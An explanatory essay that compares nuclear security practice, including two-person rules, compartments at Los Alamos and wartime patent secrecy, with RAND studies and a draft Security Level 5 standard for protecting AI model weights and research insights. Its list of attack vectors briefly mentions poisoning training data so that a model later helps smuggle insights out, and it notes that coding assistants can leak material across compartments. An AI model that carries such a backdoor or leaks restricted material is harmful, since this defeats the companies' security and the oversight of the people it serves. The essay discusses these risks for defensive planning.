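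There is no good public measurement of how often people approve requests out of habit, but there is evidence of a similar problem with alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. Guards inside the building ignored hammering on its wall because they assumed it was construction work.

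An approver may also not know enough to refuse a request. When the Los Alamos help desk restored Wen Ho Lee's account, its staff did not know why the laboratory had blocked it. A second person who sees only a name and a file number has little basis for judging the request except the requester's reputation.

Friendship and rank can make an approver reluctant to ask questions. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found that a former supervisor had threatened not to promote subordinates who reported security violations. If one of those subordinates had been the supervisor's partner under a two-person rule, the supervisor could have relied on that person to approve requests. An approver from another department, with a different manager, would be harder to pressure.

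When people share credentials, one person can pass a two-person check. Microsoft's *Why administrative passwords will never be like nuclear missile launchers* considers a login screen that requires two passwords. One person who knew both could type them, and one person with two smartcards could insert both, whereas the two officers in a missile silo are physically apart. At Los Alamos, Lee used a colleague's access number to make tapes.

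An insider can also recruit a friend, and a criminal can coerce two employees at once by threatening both their families, as in the Belfast bank robbery. If a disloyal person in the group of 25 has a one-in-twenty chance of recruiting a colleague, the chance of at least two disloyal people rises from 0.03% to about 0.15%. Most of the risk of a conspiracy then comes from recruitment, which the original calculation left out.

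Bunn and Sagan cite a database of insider crimes in which about 10% were conspiracies. This suggests that organizations should plan for conspiracies, although a share of crimes that took place does not show how likely any two employees are to conspire. Many organizations do not plan for them. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most countries with weapons-usable material, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none thought the same of a group of insiders. Yet a group of insiders at a large Russian nuclear weapons facility had tried in 1998 to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

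### Can more guards mean less security?

The political scientist Scott Sagan had made a broader argument against relying on extra people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could increase the danger they were supposed to reduce.

An added part can cause a **common-mode error**, in which it fails in a way that disables all the others. A third engine may keep an airliner flying if the other two stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy the plane. Boeing calculated that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with more. Similarly, an extra guard may be working for the attackers. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her.

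In **social shirking**, people make less effort because they believe that others will do the job. This can happen with guards and approvers, who know about each other, but not with spare engines.

**Overcompensation** occurs when people take greater risks because they think they have a backup. Sagan blamed this for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers worried that the cold would affect a rubber seal in the rocket, but launched anyway because there was a second seal, which the cold also affected. An organization might likewise let more people use its secrets because it trusts its two-person rule to catch any thief.

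In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, one of several replies to Sagan by specialists, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another but argued that Sagan's results depended on the numbers he had assumed. In Sagan's model of shirking, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. The force then became more effective than it ever was in Sagan's model, and it never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness rose to almost 100%. No public data showed which model was right, and Bunn thought the answer probably varied between sites and cultures.

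Bunn also pointed out that a small guard force may have too few people for a two-person rule. Adding guards could make the rule possible, and so protect against the traitor Sagan worried about.

Other replies, summarized in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, questioned the comparison with machinery. George Apostolakis doubted that extra guards are true backups, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job alone. John Carroll thought redundancy mainly made people feel safe. Yellman believed Sagan had exaggerated its dangers.

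Ghaffarzadegan then built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltration made security worse as managers hired more guards, and shirking wasted effort and worsened the effect of infiltration. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left less margin if an infiltrator appeared. However, the simulation assumed that the organization's ability to supervise guards stayed constant as their number grew, which makes it much easier for infiltrators to get in. The result is therefore a warning about hiring guards faster than managers can supervise them.

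Sagan's argument applies in an important way to two-person control of data, because allowing more people to approve requests gives a thief more potential accomplices. Requiring more approvals for each request instead gives each person less power, although it may encourage shirking. An organization that needs approvals around the clock will be tempted to add approvers, and the NSA's growing lists of privileged users show how easily that can happen.

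Bunn suggested settling the argument about guards with data from exercises in which mock attackers try to get into a nuclear site. Security staff could test approvers similarly, by submitting requests that ought to be refused and counting how many they approve. The tests would have to be unannounced, because approvers who expected one would read every request more carefully than usual.

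## What studies of secret research say about the cost of compartments

A two-person rule takes up a second person's time, which an organization can count. The harm done by a compartment is harder to observe. If two researchers each know half of what would solve a problem, and a rule keeps them apart, the solution comes late or never, and nobody records the delay. Much also depends on whether a laboratory keeps information only from outsiders and lets its own staff talk freely, or also restricts what staff can tell one another.

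### Groves and Szilard

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, divided its work into compartments before the Army took control, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history by the National Counterintelligence Center. In June 1940 the government's uranium committee came under a civilian research body whose rules already required compartments. After the Army took over in 1942, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, extended them from research to almost everything else. Employees could have classified information only if their jobs required it, and only as much as they needed. Managers were to organize employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The project even sent out blueprints for its production plants in pieces, so that no one could easily work out what the plants were for.

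Looking back on the policy he had set, Groves called compartments "the very heart of security" and thought they also saved time. He believed that people who knew only what their jobs required would "stick to their knitting". He argued that the project existed to make a particular product, not to satisfy its scientists' curiosity.

Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to realize that an atomic bomb was possible, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months. The scientists had failed to see that they could produce enough uranium-235, the light form of uranium, to make bombs. He said the facts were available, but nobody had put them together because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

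Newspaper clippings at the UC San Diego Library give more of Szilard's reasoning. He thought the Americans should have reached this conclusion by the fall of 1940. British scientists, who did not work in compartments, reached it and told the United States in mid-1941. Without the delay, he said, the Americans would probably have had bombs before the Allied invasion of Europe, with the spring of 1944 as his "best guess."

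The comparison with Britain is the best part of Szilard's case, because it identifies a specific conclusion that a group without compartments reached sooner. But the British and American efforts also differed in other ways. The lost months, from the fall of 1940 to the middle of 1941, add up to less than a year, so they would have to have caused further delay later for his claim to hold. They also came before Groves joined the project, although one news report of the testimony said that Szilard blamed Army officers.

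An earlier idea would not necessarily have produced a bomb earlier by the same amount, because the project also had to build enormous plants to make the uranium and plutonium. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), the historian Stanley Goldberg emphasizes that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. A delay in the scientific work would have mattered less if another part was already holding up the project.

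Compartments limited what laboratories could tell each other. In June 1943, Groves met Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and they agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both. The agreement listed what staff could share, who could share it, and whether to use reports, letters or visits. It excluded some information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. Information on the most sensitive subjects could be shared only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Anyone who needed information the agreement did not cover had to apply to Groves or his district engineer.

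Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that these rules might be too strict. Within weeks, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller thought the contact between Los Alamos and the other sites was inadequate. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after about a month because he found the policy so depressing. The physicist James Franck thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. His criticism is more credible because he accepted that the Army had needed to be unrelenting, but neither he nor anyone else measured how much time the project lost.

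### Open talks inside the fence

Oppenheimer got an exception for his own laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a bargain in which the scientists could communicate freely with one another and in return accepted tight controls on contact with the outside world, including fences, passes, censorship of personal mail and travel restrictions. Anyone could see a document if it would help them work more effectively. Group leaders could approve access to particular items, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance. The library kept a list of who had permission to see secret documents.

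The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Oppenheimer insisted that such exchanges were essential to solving difficult problems, according to the Nuclear Museum. Groves objected that the talks covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that they were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding others, such as technicians. Groves also banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, although Los Alamos needed this information.

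There was a good reason to treat Los Alamos differently from a production plant, where an operator could run a machine without knowing what it was making. The scientists at Los Alamos had to invent a device whose parts affected one another, and Groves could not tell in advance which scientists would need which information. Open discussion was also less risky there because the fence made it harder for careless remarks to reach outsiders.

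The fence around Los Alamos did not stop spies who worked inside it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission, passed detailed information on weapon design to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, separately did the same. Open discussion may have helped them learn about work beyond their own, but even under stricter compartments they would have known the secrets their jobs required. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, also passed on secrets, though he was not one of the scientific staff for whom the colloquium was meant.

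Soviet agents also obtained technical information from the project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, so espionage was not confined to Los Alamos, where discussion was most open. The National Counterintelligence Center judged the leaks from Los Alamos the most useful to the Soviet Union. This may be because of the openness there, or only because the bomb was designed there.

### Wartime patents

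Patents provide better measurements, though of a different kind of secrecy. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25. The inventions ranged from radar to synthetic rubber. An order suspended the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. On November 30, 1945, officials lifted almost all the remaining orders.

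Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass release to study how secrecy affects later invention. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications, 6,353 of which had become patents by 1979. His main comparison group was 13,131 patents that officials had considered making secret but did not. He excluded Manhattan Project patents because most stayed secret after 1945. He measured follow-on invention by checking whether later patents cited each patent.

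Gross compared patents kept secret for long periods with those kept secret for short ones. Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and these patents eventually received more citations than others in the same field and year, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would have been misleading. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 was usually released within months. If secrecy itself discourages later work, the early secret patents should do worse than the late ones, relative to open patents of the same age and type.

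Among patents held by inventors and firms without contracts from the main wartime research agency, they did:

| Year of application | Chance of ever being cited, compared with similar patents that officials considered but left open |
|---|---|
| 1940 | About 6.5 percentage points lower |
| 1945 | About 6.5 percentage points higher |

The advantage in 1945 probably reflects the importance of the inventions that officials selected. Gross estimates the effect of longer secrecy as the change between the two years, about 13 points. Two checks support this estimate. Patents that officials considered but did not make secret showed no such change. Secrecy also had no detectable effect on how often firms cited their own patents, as one would expect if the problem was that other people could not read them.

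Secrecy had no detectable effect on the patents of the agency's contractors, or in the sample as a whole. Contractors could ask permission to show secret inventions to trusted suppliers, and this limited sharing may have preserved much of the later work. But contractors also had the government as a customer, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years. Inventors who applied for patents three or four years later were less likely to build on inventions that had been kept secret for a long time, but the difference faded among later applications. Because the patent office did not print citations until 1947, Gross also traced new technical words from patent titles and found a similar pattern.

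Firms that had a larger share of their patent applications in a field made secret were more likely to stop patenting in that field after the war. The effect lasted through at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogs contained almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents.

The orders appear to have kept the inventions out of public view. New words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when officials lifted most of the orders. This evidence concerns only publication, so it does not show whether foreign spies had already obtained the inventions.

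Gross's results are also hard to interpret because a secrecy order did more than stop people from sharing information. It also withheld the patent and could stop a firm from selling the product. A small firm may have left a field because it could no longer make money there, even if it had all the knowledge it needed. The drop in citations is better evidence of what restricting information does, but it mostly concerns people outside the firm that made the invention. Gross did not study whether a firm's own engineers could talk to one another, so his estimates are weak evidence about compartments inside a laboratory.

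### When less contact helps

More contact does not always improve research, because people who see a good answer may stop looking for a better one. *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, a 2007 paper by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, explored this problem with a computer simulation of 100 problem solvers working on the same problem. Each had a complete solution, a string of 20 ones and zeros, and every possible string had a score. Each digit's effect on the score depended on several other digits, so there were many good solutions that no single change could improve, and some were much better than others.

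In each round, the program compared a solver's string with those of the solvers connected to it. If any of those strings had a higher score, the solver copied the best one. If not, the program changed one digit of the solver's own string and kept the change if it raised the score.

When every solver was connected to every other, a good solution spread immediately and the average score rose quickly. But soon they all had the same solution, which was often not the best available. When each was connected only to its neighbors in a line, good solutions spread slowly, and distant solvers had time to find better ones. The average score in the line was lower at first but higher in the end, so limited contact was an advantage only if the group had enough time.

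Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested a related idea on people. They gave groups of three the traveling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places, and randomly assigned each group to one of three conditions.

| Contact with the other two people | Average solution | How often the group found the best route |
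|---|---|---|
| None | Worse | Often |
| Constant | Better | Less often |
| Intermittent | Better | Often |

Groups with intermittent contact had most of the advantages of the other two conditions. Their solutions improved most when they saw one another's work after a period apart. Letting people save their best solution and reload it later had an effect like constant contact, raising the average but making people explore less.

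The Harvard Gazette's *Collaborate on complex problems, but only intermittently* (2018) presented the result as a lesson for the workplace, which is a large extrapolation from groups of three solving a route puzzle. Anyone can measure the length of a route, but researchers often disagree about whether an idea is good.

A more important difference for anyone designing compartments is that everyone in both studies had the whole problem. The researchers limited only how much, or how often, people saw of one another's answers. A need-to-know rule can instead give each person a different part of the problem, which is what Szilard complained about. The studies support having several teams that each know enough to find a complete solution and that compare their work from time to time. They are not evidence that a team works better when each member knows only part of the problem.

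Szilard told the senators that security rules had stopped American scientists from discussing plutonium production with Canadian colleagues, who then developed a more efficient process. He meant this as a criticism of secrecy, but it may also show a benefit of keeping research groups apart. The Canadians might have looked less hard for another method if they had already had the American one.

### Los Alamos and Livermore as each other's critics

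The weapons laboratories have deliberately kept two teams for decades. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design warheads, and the government could test the warheads by exploding them. Since the United States stopped such tests in 1992, the laboratories have relied much more on checking each other's work.

The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes how two laboratories compare simulations of a weapon's physics package. The laboratories use different computer codes and models of the physics. If they simulate the same weapon and get similar results, they have more confidence in both. If the results differ, they look for the reason, which often improves their understanding of the weapon.

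Since 2008, each laboratory director has been able to ask a team at the other laboratory to assess the weapons that director is responsible for. The team uses its own methods and reports directly to the director who asked. The director considers the team's report and the response from designers at the director's own laboratory before writing the yearly assessment of the weapons.

None of this would be possible if each laboratory could see only its own designs. A reviewer who has only part of a design may miss a problem in how the parts work together. DOE used to presume that Q-cleared staff could see complete designs, which suited this work. As of 2015, each of the three laboratories took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, and about half involved people from outside the laboratory. Requiring a new special approval each time could have caused considerable delays.

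The Reliable Replacement Warhead study, a design competition between Los Alamos and Livermore, shows the harm of keeping teams apart too long. Both teams produced innovative designs, but their experts could not criticize each other's ideas or respond to criticism before they formally presented the final designs to NNSA and the potential users. The National Academies concluded that this reduced the value of the study and that the way it was conducted caused deep resentment. The problem was how the competition was organized, and there is no indication that a classification rule kept the experts apart.

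Too much contact could also weaken the reviews. Staff and managers often move between the two laboratories, and officials have encouraged them to share codes and methods. Some observers worried that the laboratories would become too similar to catch each other's mistakes. The National Academies advised the directors to watch who served on review panels and recommended keeping separate design teams with different methods. This advice resembles the result with intermittent contact, in which people benefited from working apart and then comparing answers.

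Sandia has a different problem because no other American laboratory has its full range of expertise in nonnuclear parts. It can test many of those parts directly, but in 2014 its reviews of them only occasionally included outside experts. A separate organization that knows enough to review a laboratory's work is expensive to maintain, and most laboratories do not have one.

The National Academies' conclusions are expert judgments based largely on what the laboratories told the committee. The committee did not compare similar weapons with and without outside review, so it could not estimate how many mistakes the reviews prevented.

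### Need to know and need to share

The strongest official criticism of need to know concerned intelligence work. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that American agencies had failed to combine what they knew about the hijackers. In early 2000, for example, the Central Intelligence Agency learned that one al-Qaeda suspect had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. The Federal Bureau of Investigation did not begin looking for the two men, both of whom were among the hijackers, until late August 2001.

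The 9/11 Commission argued that need to know assumes officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also thought the incentives were wrong, since employees could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It wanted agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" culture. The argument also applies to research, because scientists often do not know what information they need until they see it.

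In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, which published them. The State Department had made the cables widely available on SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network, as part of the effort to share more information after 2001. After the leak, it cut off access to its cable database from that network. An analyst in Iraq had no evident need for cables from embassies all over the world, so the case is good evidence that broad access can allow one disloyal employee to cause a very large leak. Snowden's case supports the point less directly, because much of his access came from his work as an administrator.

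Manning's leak does not refute all of the commission's proposals. The commission had recommended that agencies first share a version of each report without the most sensitive details, let readers ask for more, and record who saw what. People could then have discovered what they needed without agencies giving everyone access to everything. But a record would help only if somebody acted on it, and Los Alamos had failed to act on its monitoring system's warnings about Wen Ho Lee.

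The commission, like Szilard, criticized restrictions on sharing information between people who worked on the same problem. Gross studied secrecy that separated inventors from the rest of the world. His work shows that such secrecy can delay other people's inventions for several years, but a group that keeps secrets from outsiders can still share ideas internally, as the scientists at Los Alamos did. Compartments within the group can delay its own work. The evidence for that delay consists of testimony, expert judgment and a few cases in which people failed to combine what they knew, so there is no reliable estimate of how much time a compartment adds to a research project.

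## Expert studies and draft standards for protecting AI models

Szilard and Groves argued about compartmentalization from experience, but no AI company is known to have run its research under the strictest nuclear-style controls. The evidence on what those controls would involve therefore comes from experts' judgments. RAND (2024) collected experts' judgments about protecting model weights, and a second RAND team did the same for algorithmic insights two years later. A nonprofit task force has since drafted a standard for the highest security level on RAND's scale.

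### Five attackers and five security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and six did information security for the government. The others were industry security specialists, independent AI experts and insider-threat specialists. With their help, the researchers divided possible thieves into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each of the report's five security levels is the protection needed to stop thieves in the class with the same number.

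| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
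| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definition of level 5 is less certain than those of the other levels. A system at one of the first four levels can "likely" stop its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations. For a level 5 system, someone could "plausibly" claim that it stops most of its class's operations.

To decide which protections belonged at each level, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of stealing weights, from exploiting outdated software to an armed break-in. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker against an ordinary technology company with basic security. The researchers assigned each protection to the lowest level at which the attack it countered scored above 1. Eight attacks were probably infeasible for the first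 three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a company aiming for level 3 does not need defenses against them. The researchers then adjusted the levels in several rounds of consultation.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and the published scores roughly summarize their opinions rather than average them. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, supply chains, the recruitment of spies, and what states can do. Levels 4 and 5 therefore rest on the judgments that experts disputed most. At these levels the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, as it often is for nuclear weapons data.

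At level 2, a company keeps its weights on servers and off laptops. Level 3 is the first level meant to stop insiders and the first to include two-person control. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the controls on sensitive operations include approval by more than one person. RAND also wanted companies to cut the number of people with access. In the earlier calculation about disloyal employees, this reduced the risk more than adding a second approver did.

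An employee who copied files on his own, as Wen Ho Lee did, would belong to class 3. Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, could have been part of an operation in class 4 or 5. In both cases, an employer would have seen an authorized scientist handling documents, so it cannot easily tell which class of insider it faces.

In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. RAND presented the measures for each security level as a benchmark to adapt rather than a set of rules to comply with, and acknowledged that a fixed list can distract security staff from their own organization's needs.

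### Why ideas are harder to protect than files

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply a stolen insight can use it in every later model, whereas stealing a model's weights provides one working model.

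The large size of model weights helps protect them, but some of the most valuable insights are small. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An insight may also exist in several forms at once, such as code, an internal document and an engineer's memory, and a thief needs only one of them. The researchers therefore did not match specific protections to kinds of insight.

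The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten through written worksheets. Two weeks before the workshop, participants received an assignment asking which attacks were feasible and which protections worked. The researchers combined yes-or-no answers into a five-point scale and calculated "gap scores", which compared the attackers' perceived ability with the perceived strength of the defenses. A large gap suggested that a security level was too weak or stricter than it needed to be. They also held eight 45-minute interviews, then asked participants and people connected with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to criticize a draft.

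The experts answered yes or no, so a high score means that many of them thought an attack was possible, not that each of them thought it was easy. The report refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments and does not contain them.

Four of the 20 experts specialized in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in hardware security and three in attacks that use human sources. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was well qualified to judge how a spy might steal an insight, but less qualified to judge how much the defenses would harm research.

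### The 44 ways to steal an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and say that 38 come from the report on weights. That report also listed 38, but the match is a coincidence, because the newer list adds some attacks, such as seduction and leaks through coding assistants, and drops others, such as password cracking.

The researchers identify six attacks as specific to insights:

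- surveillance from outside the organization
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- drawing information out of an employee in conversation
- obtaining information from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later helps to smuggle insights out

The first five exploit what people can see, hear or remember. A company could encrypt every file and still be open to them.

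The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, careless employees, former staff or compromised outside software. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake. At the workshop, human sources were consistently the highest-priority concern, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

AI tools could also undermine compartments. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase would have the same kind of power as a system administrator, and it might answer an engineer's question with material from a project the engineer has no permission to see.

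### What each insight level requires

The benchmarks for insights are cumulative, and they add to the measures that already protect weights. A company can aim for a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

| Insight level | Main additions | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests | None |
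| 2 | Access based on a person's role; encrypted communication; security training; exit procedures for departing staff | Informal need to know |
| 3 | Insider-threat monitoring; screening of new staff; no personal devices or removable media for AI research | Codewords, lists of authorized people, and logged transfers |
| 4 | Systems isolated from the internet; shielded rooms; travel limits; searches at exits; two people for the most sensitive insights | Separate encryption keys, and software that tracks copies |
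| 5 | Government clearances or an equivalent; no remote work; possible on-site housing | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers; two people for physical transfers |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular attacker. They do not say which insights deserve protection or which level a company should choose, and they leave open whether society would be better off if some insights spread. They say that most companies could adopt levels 1 and 2 quickly, and that leading developers could probably begin on level 3 now. They advise companies that might someday need level 4 or 5 to start planning early, because secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange. A company could follow this advice to keep its options open without ever moving to level 5.

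At level 4, nobody can open the most sensitive insights alone, which is stricter than DOE's published orders on reading weapon data. This rule can work for documents and code repositories, but not for ideas a researcher already remembers. For those, the benchmark uses travel limits, reviews of publications and social media, and a duty to report relationships that might expose someone to pressure. At level 5, staff with access to the most sensitive insights may have to live on or near the site.

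### How compartments tighten

An appendix follows one request through the levels at an imaginary company. One team has developed a training recipe that saves much computing power. Dr. Chen, on another team, has to decide which training data to prioritize, so she wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and an employee downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, she reads it in a secured internal repository, but anyone who steals any employee's login can read it too.

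1. **Level 2:** Her manager asks the leader of the recipe team, who sends a summary that answers her question. The only barrier is the managers' judgment.
2. **Level 3:** The recipe belongs to a compartment with a codeword. The compartment's owner authorizes the transfer, and someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged material before.
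3. **Level 4:** Two people have to approve the request. Her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked, and her computer tags any document she bases on it. Her compartment uses different encryption keys, so a thief who controlled every server in it still could not read the recipe.
4. **Level 5:** She does not know who works on the recipe. Administrators who cannot see technical material pass on her request. Two researchers prepare the summary in a separate building, a security officer reviews it, and it travels on removable media under a two-person rule.

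The researchers call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting insights because a company cannot put all its insights in one guarded place, as it can with weights. It has to assume that a thief will get into some part of the organization, so it must limit what the thief can find there. Compartments also leave fewer people who know enough to reproduce the company's methods alone. The experts strongly agreed on this point.

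For the same reason, the researchers expect strict security to reduce productivity more when it protects insights than when it protects weights. Most people who use weights never need to copy the file, so a company can restrict copying without restricting much of their work. Researchers share insights in conversations and documents, so protecting insights means restricting both. At level 5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this particularly difficult in AI research, where people often have to combine insights from several areas. Szilard made the same complaint about the Manhattan Project. DOE, by contrast, let one person have access to several Sigma categories.

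The example shows what a thief loses more clearly than what Dr. Chen loses. From level 2 on, someone else decides which facts she needs. A good summary answers her question, but she has no chance to notice something in the recipe that its authors overlooked. The appendix does not estimate how long she would wait at each level or how often a summary would have too little detail to be useful.

Some experts with backgrounds in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms, soundproofing and similar measures were necessary or worth their cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The experts also disagreed about measures that slow research or change a company's culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether the protection was worth the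 expense. That depends on the value of a company's insights, and a workshop on security could not settle it.

### A draft standard for level 5

The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that its mission is to give American AI laboratories the option of reaching level 5. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the task force's first draft, dated March, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

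The aim is for a company to be able to operate at level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. One main intended use is protecting AI systems that can almost fully automate AI research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. States would have a strong incentive to steal such a system. Its owner might earn more by using it for internal research than by selling access to it, which would make it easier to cut the system off from the internet.

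This first version, a supplement to NIST's standard catalog of security controls, covers only the requirements that take years to prepare. Its authors expect a complete standard to include many more.

One requirement is that every computer on the protected network, and every place where people use the network, be in a "Red Zone", a shielded room built to rules based on those for the intelligence agencies' most sensitive information. Wireless devices would be banned, and so would windows unless safety codes require them.

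Secure AI chips take even longer to obtain, because manufacturers have to design the protections into the chip and AI companies must ask for them years before delivery. At level 5, a chip would have to keep its data secret from the computer that hosts it, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips, and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial manufacturers do not try to defend against physical attacks.

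Within the network, the weights stay in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that even an undetected thief could not copy out a large model in a useful amount of time. Only approved and digitally signed software can run inside. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly, so staff would have to carry large transfers between them on encrypted media. The authors acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and they list the problem among their main open questions.

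These enclaves are compartments for machines and files. Research that does not need direct access to the weights takes place elsewhere on the protected network, where AI systems can also run experiments in confined environments. The draft includes important research and software among the assets to protect, but it does not divide them by subject as the RAND team's compartments do. It therefore hinders research less than those compartments would, but it also protects ideas less well.

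### Vetting and two-person control in the draft

The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels by access to protected models and critical systems. Everyone completes a private version of the SF-86, the government's background questionnaire for security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, which is close to the yearly recertification in DOE's Human Reliability Program. People at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions after they leave the company.

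The draft standard uses two-person control in two ways. First, two people must approve sensitive operations on protected models or on the keys that encrypt them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian at the highest sensitivity level. A company can enforce this by splitting a key or by building the approvals into its software. Each company decides which operations count as sensitive, so two companies could comply while applying the rule to very different amounts of work.

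Second, two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Someone at the highest sensitivity level must continuously escort anyone below it.

Read literally, the second rule would affect far more people than the custodians of the weights. Because every access point to the protected network is in a Red Zone, a researcher who never touches the weights would still need either the highest level of vetting or an escort. A company would have to either give much of its research staff the highest level, which would enlarge the group the system is supposed to keep small, or provide a great many escorts. A working revision of the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3* control refers instead to people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, probably a much smaller group.

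### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns research speed. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the drawbacks of strict security, warns that researchers might be unable to export large amounts of data from an experiment because the data could reveal too much about the weights. They might also be barred from using the newest models in their work, a restriction that would slow them more as the models improve. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. Frequent interruptions for security could also damage the culture that had let the company move fast.

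The draft standard addresses some of these concerns. It lets protected models write and run experiments outside the enclaves, so researchers would not have to give up their best AI tools. It also suggests processing data inside an enclave and sending out only the results. It does less for interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings and often needs the weights. That work would have to take place inside an enclave, where the draft prohibits interactive coding. After changing a line of code, a researcher would have to wait for someone to test and sign the new version before running it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly ask AI companies for suggestions on discussion and culture.

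Another objection is that companies will not follow through. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical review of their plans, argues that strong security is expensive, that companies are likely to abandon their current plans, and that their own safety policies explicitly allow this. It adds that a company may develop a dangerous model before the security it needs is ready. The SL5 Task Force shares this second concern and thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts leading companies at roughly level 3.

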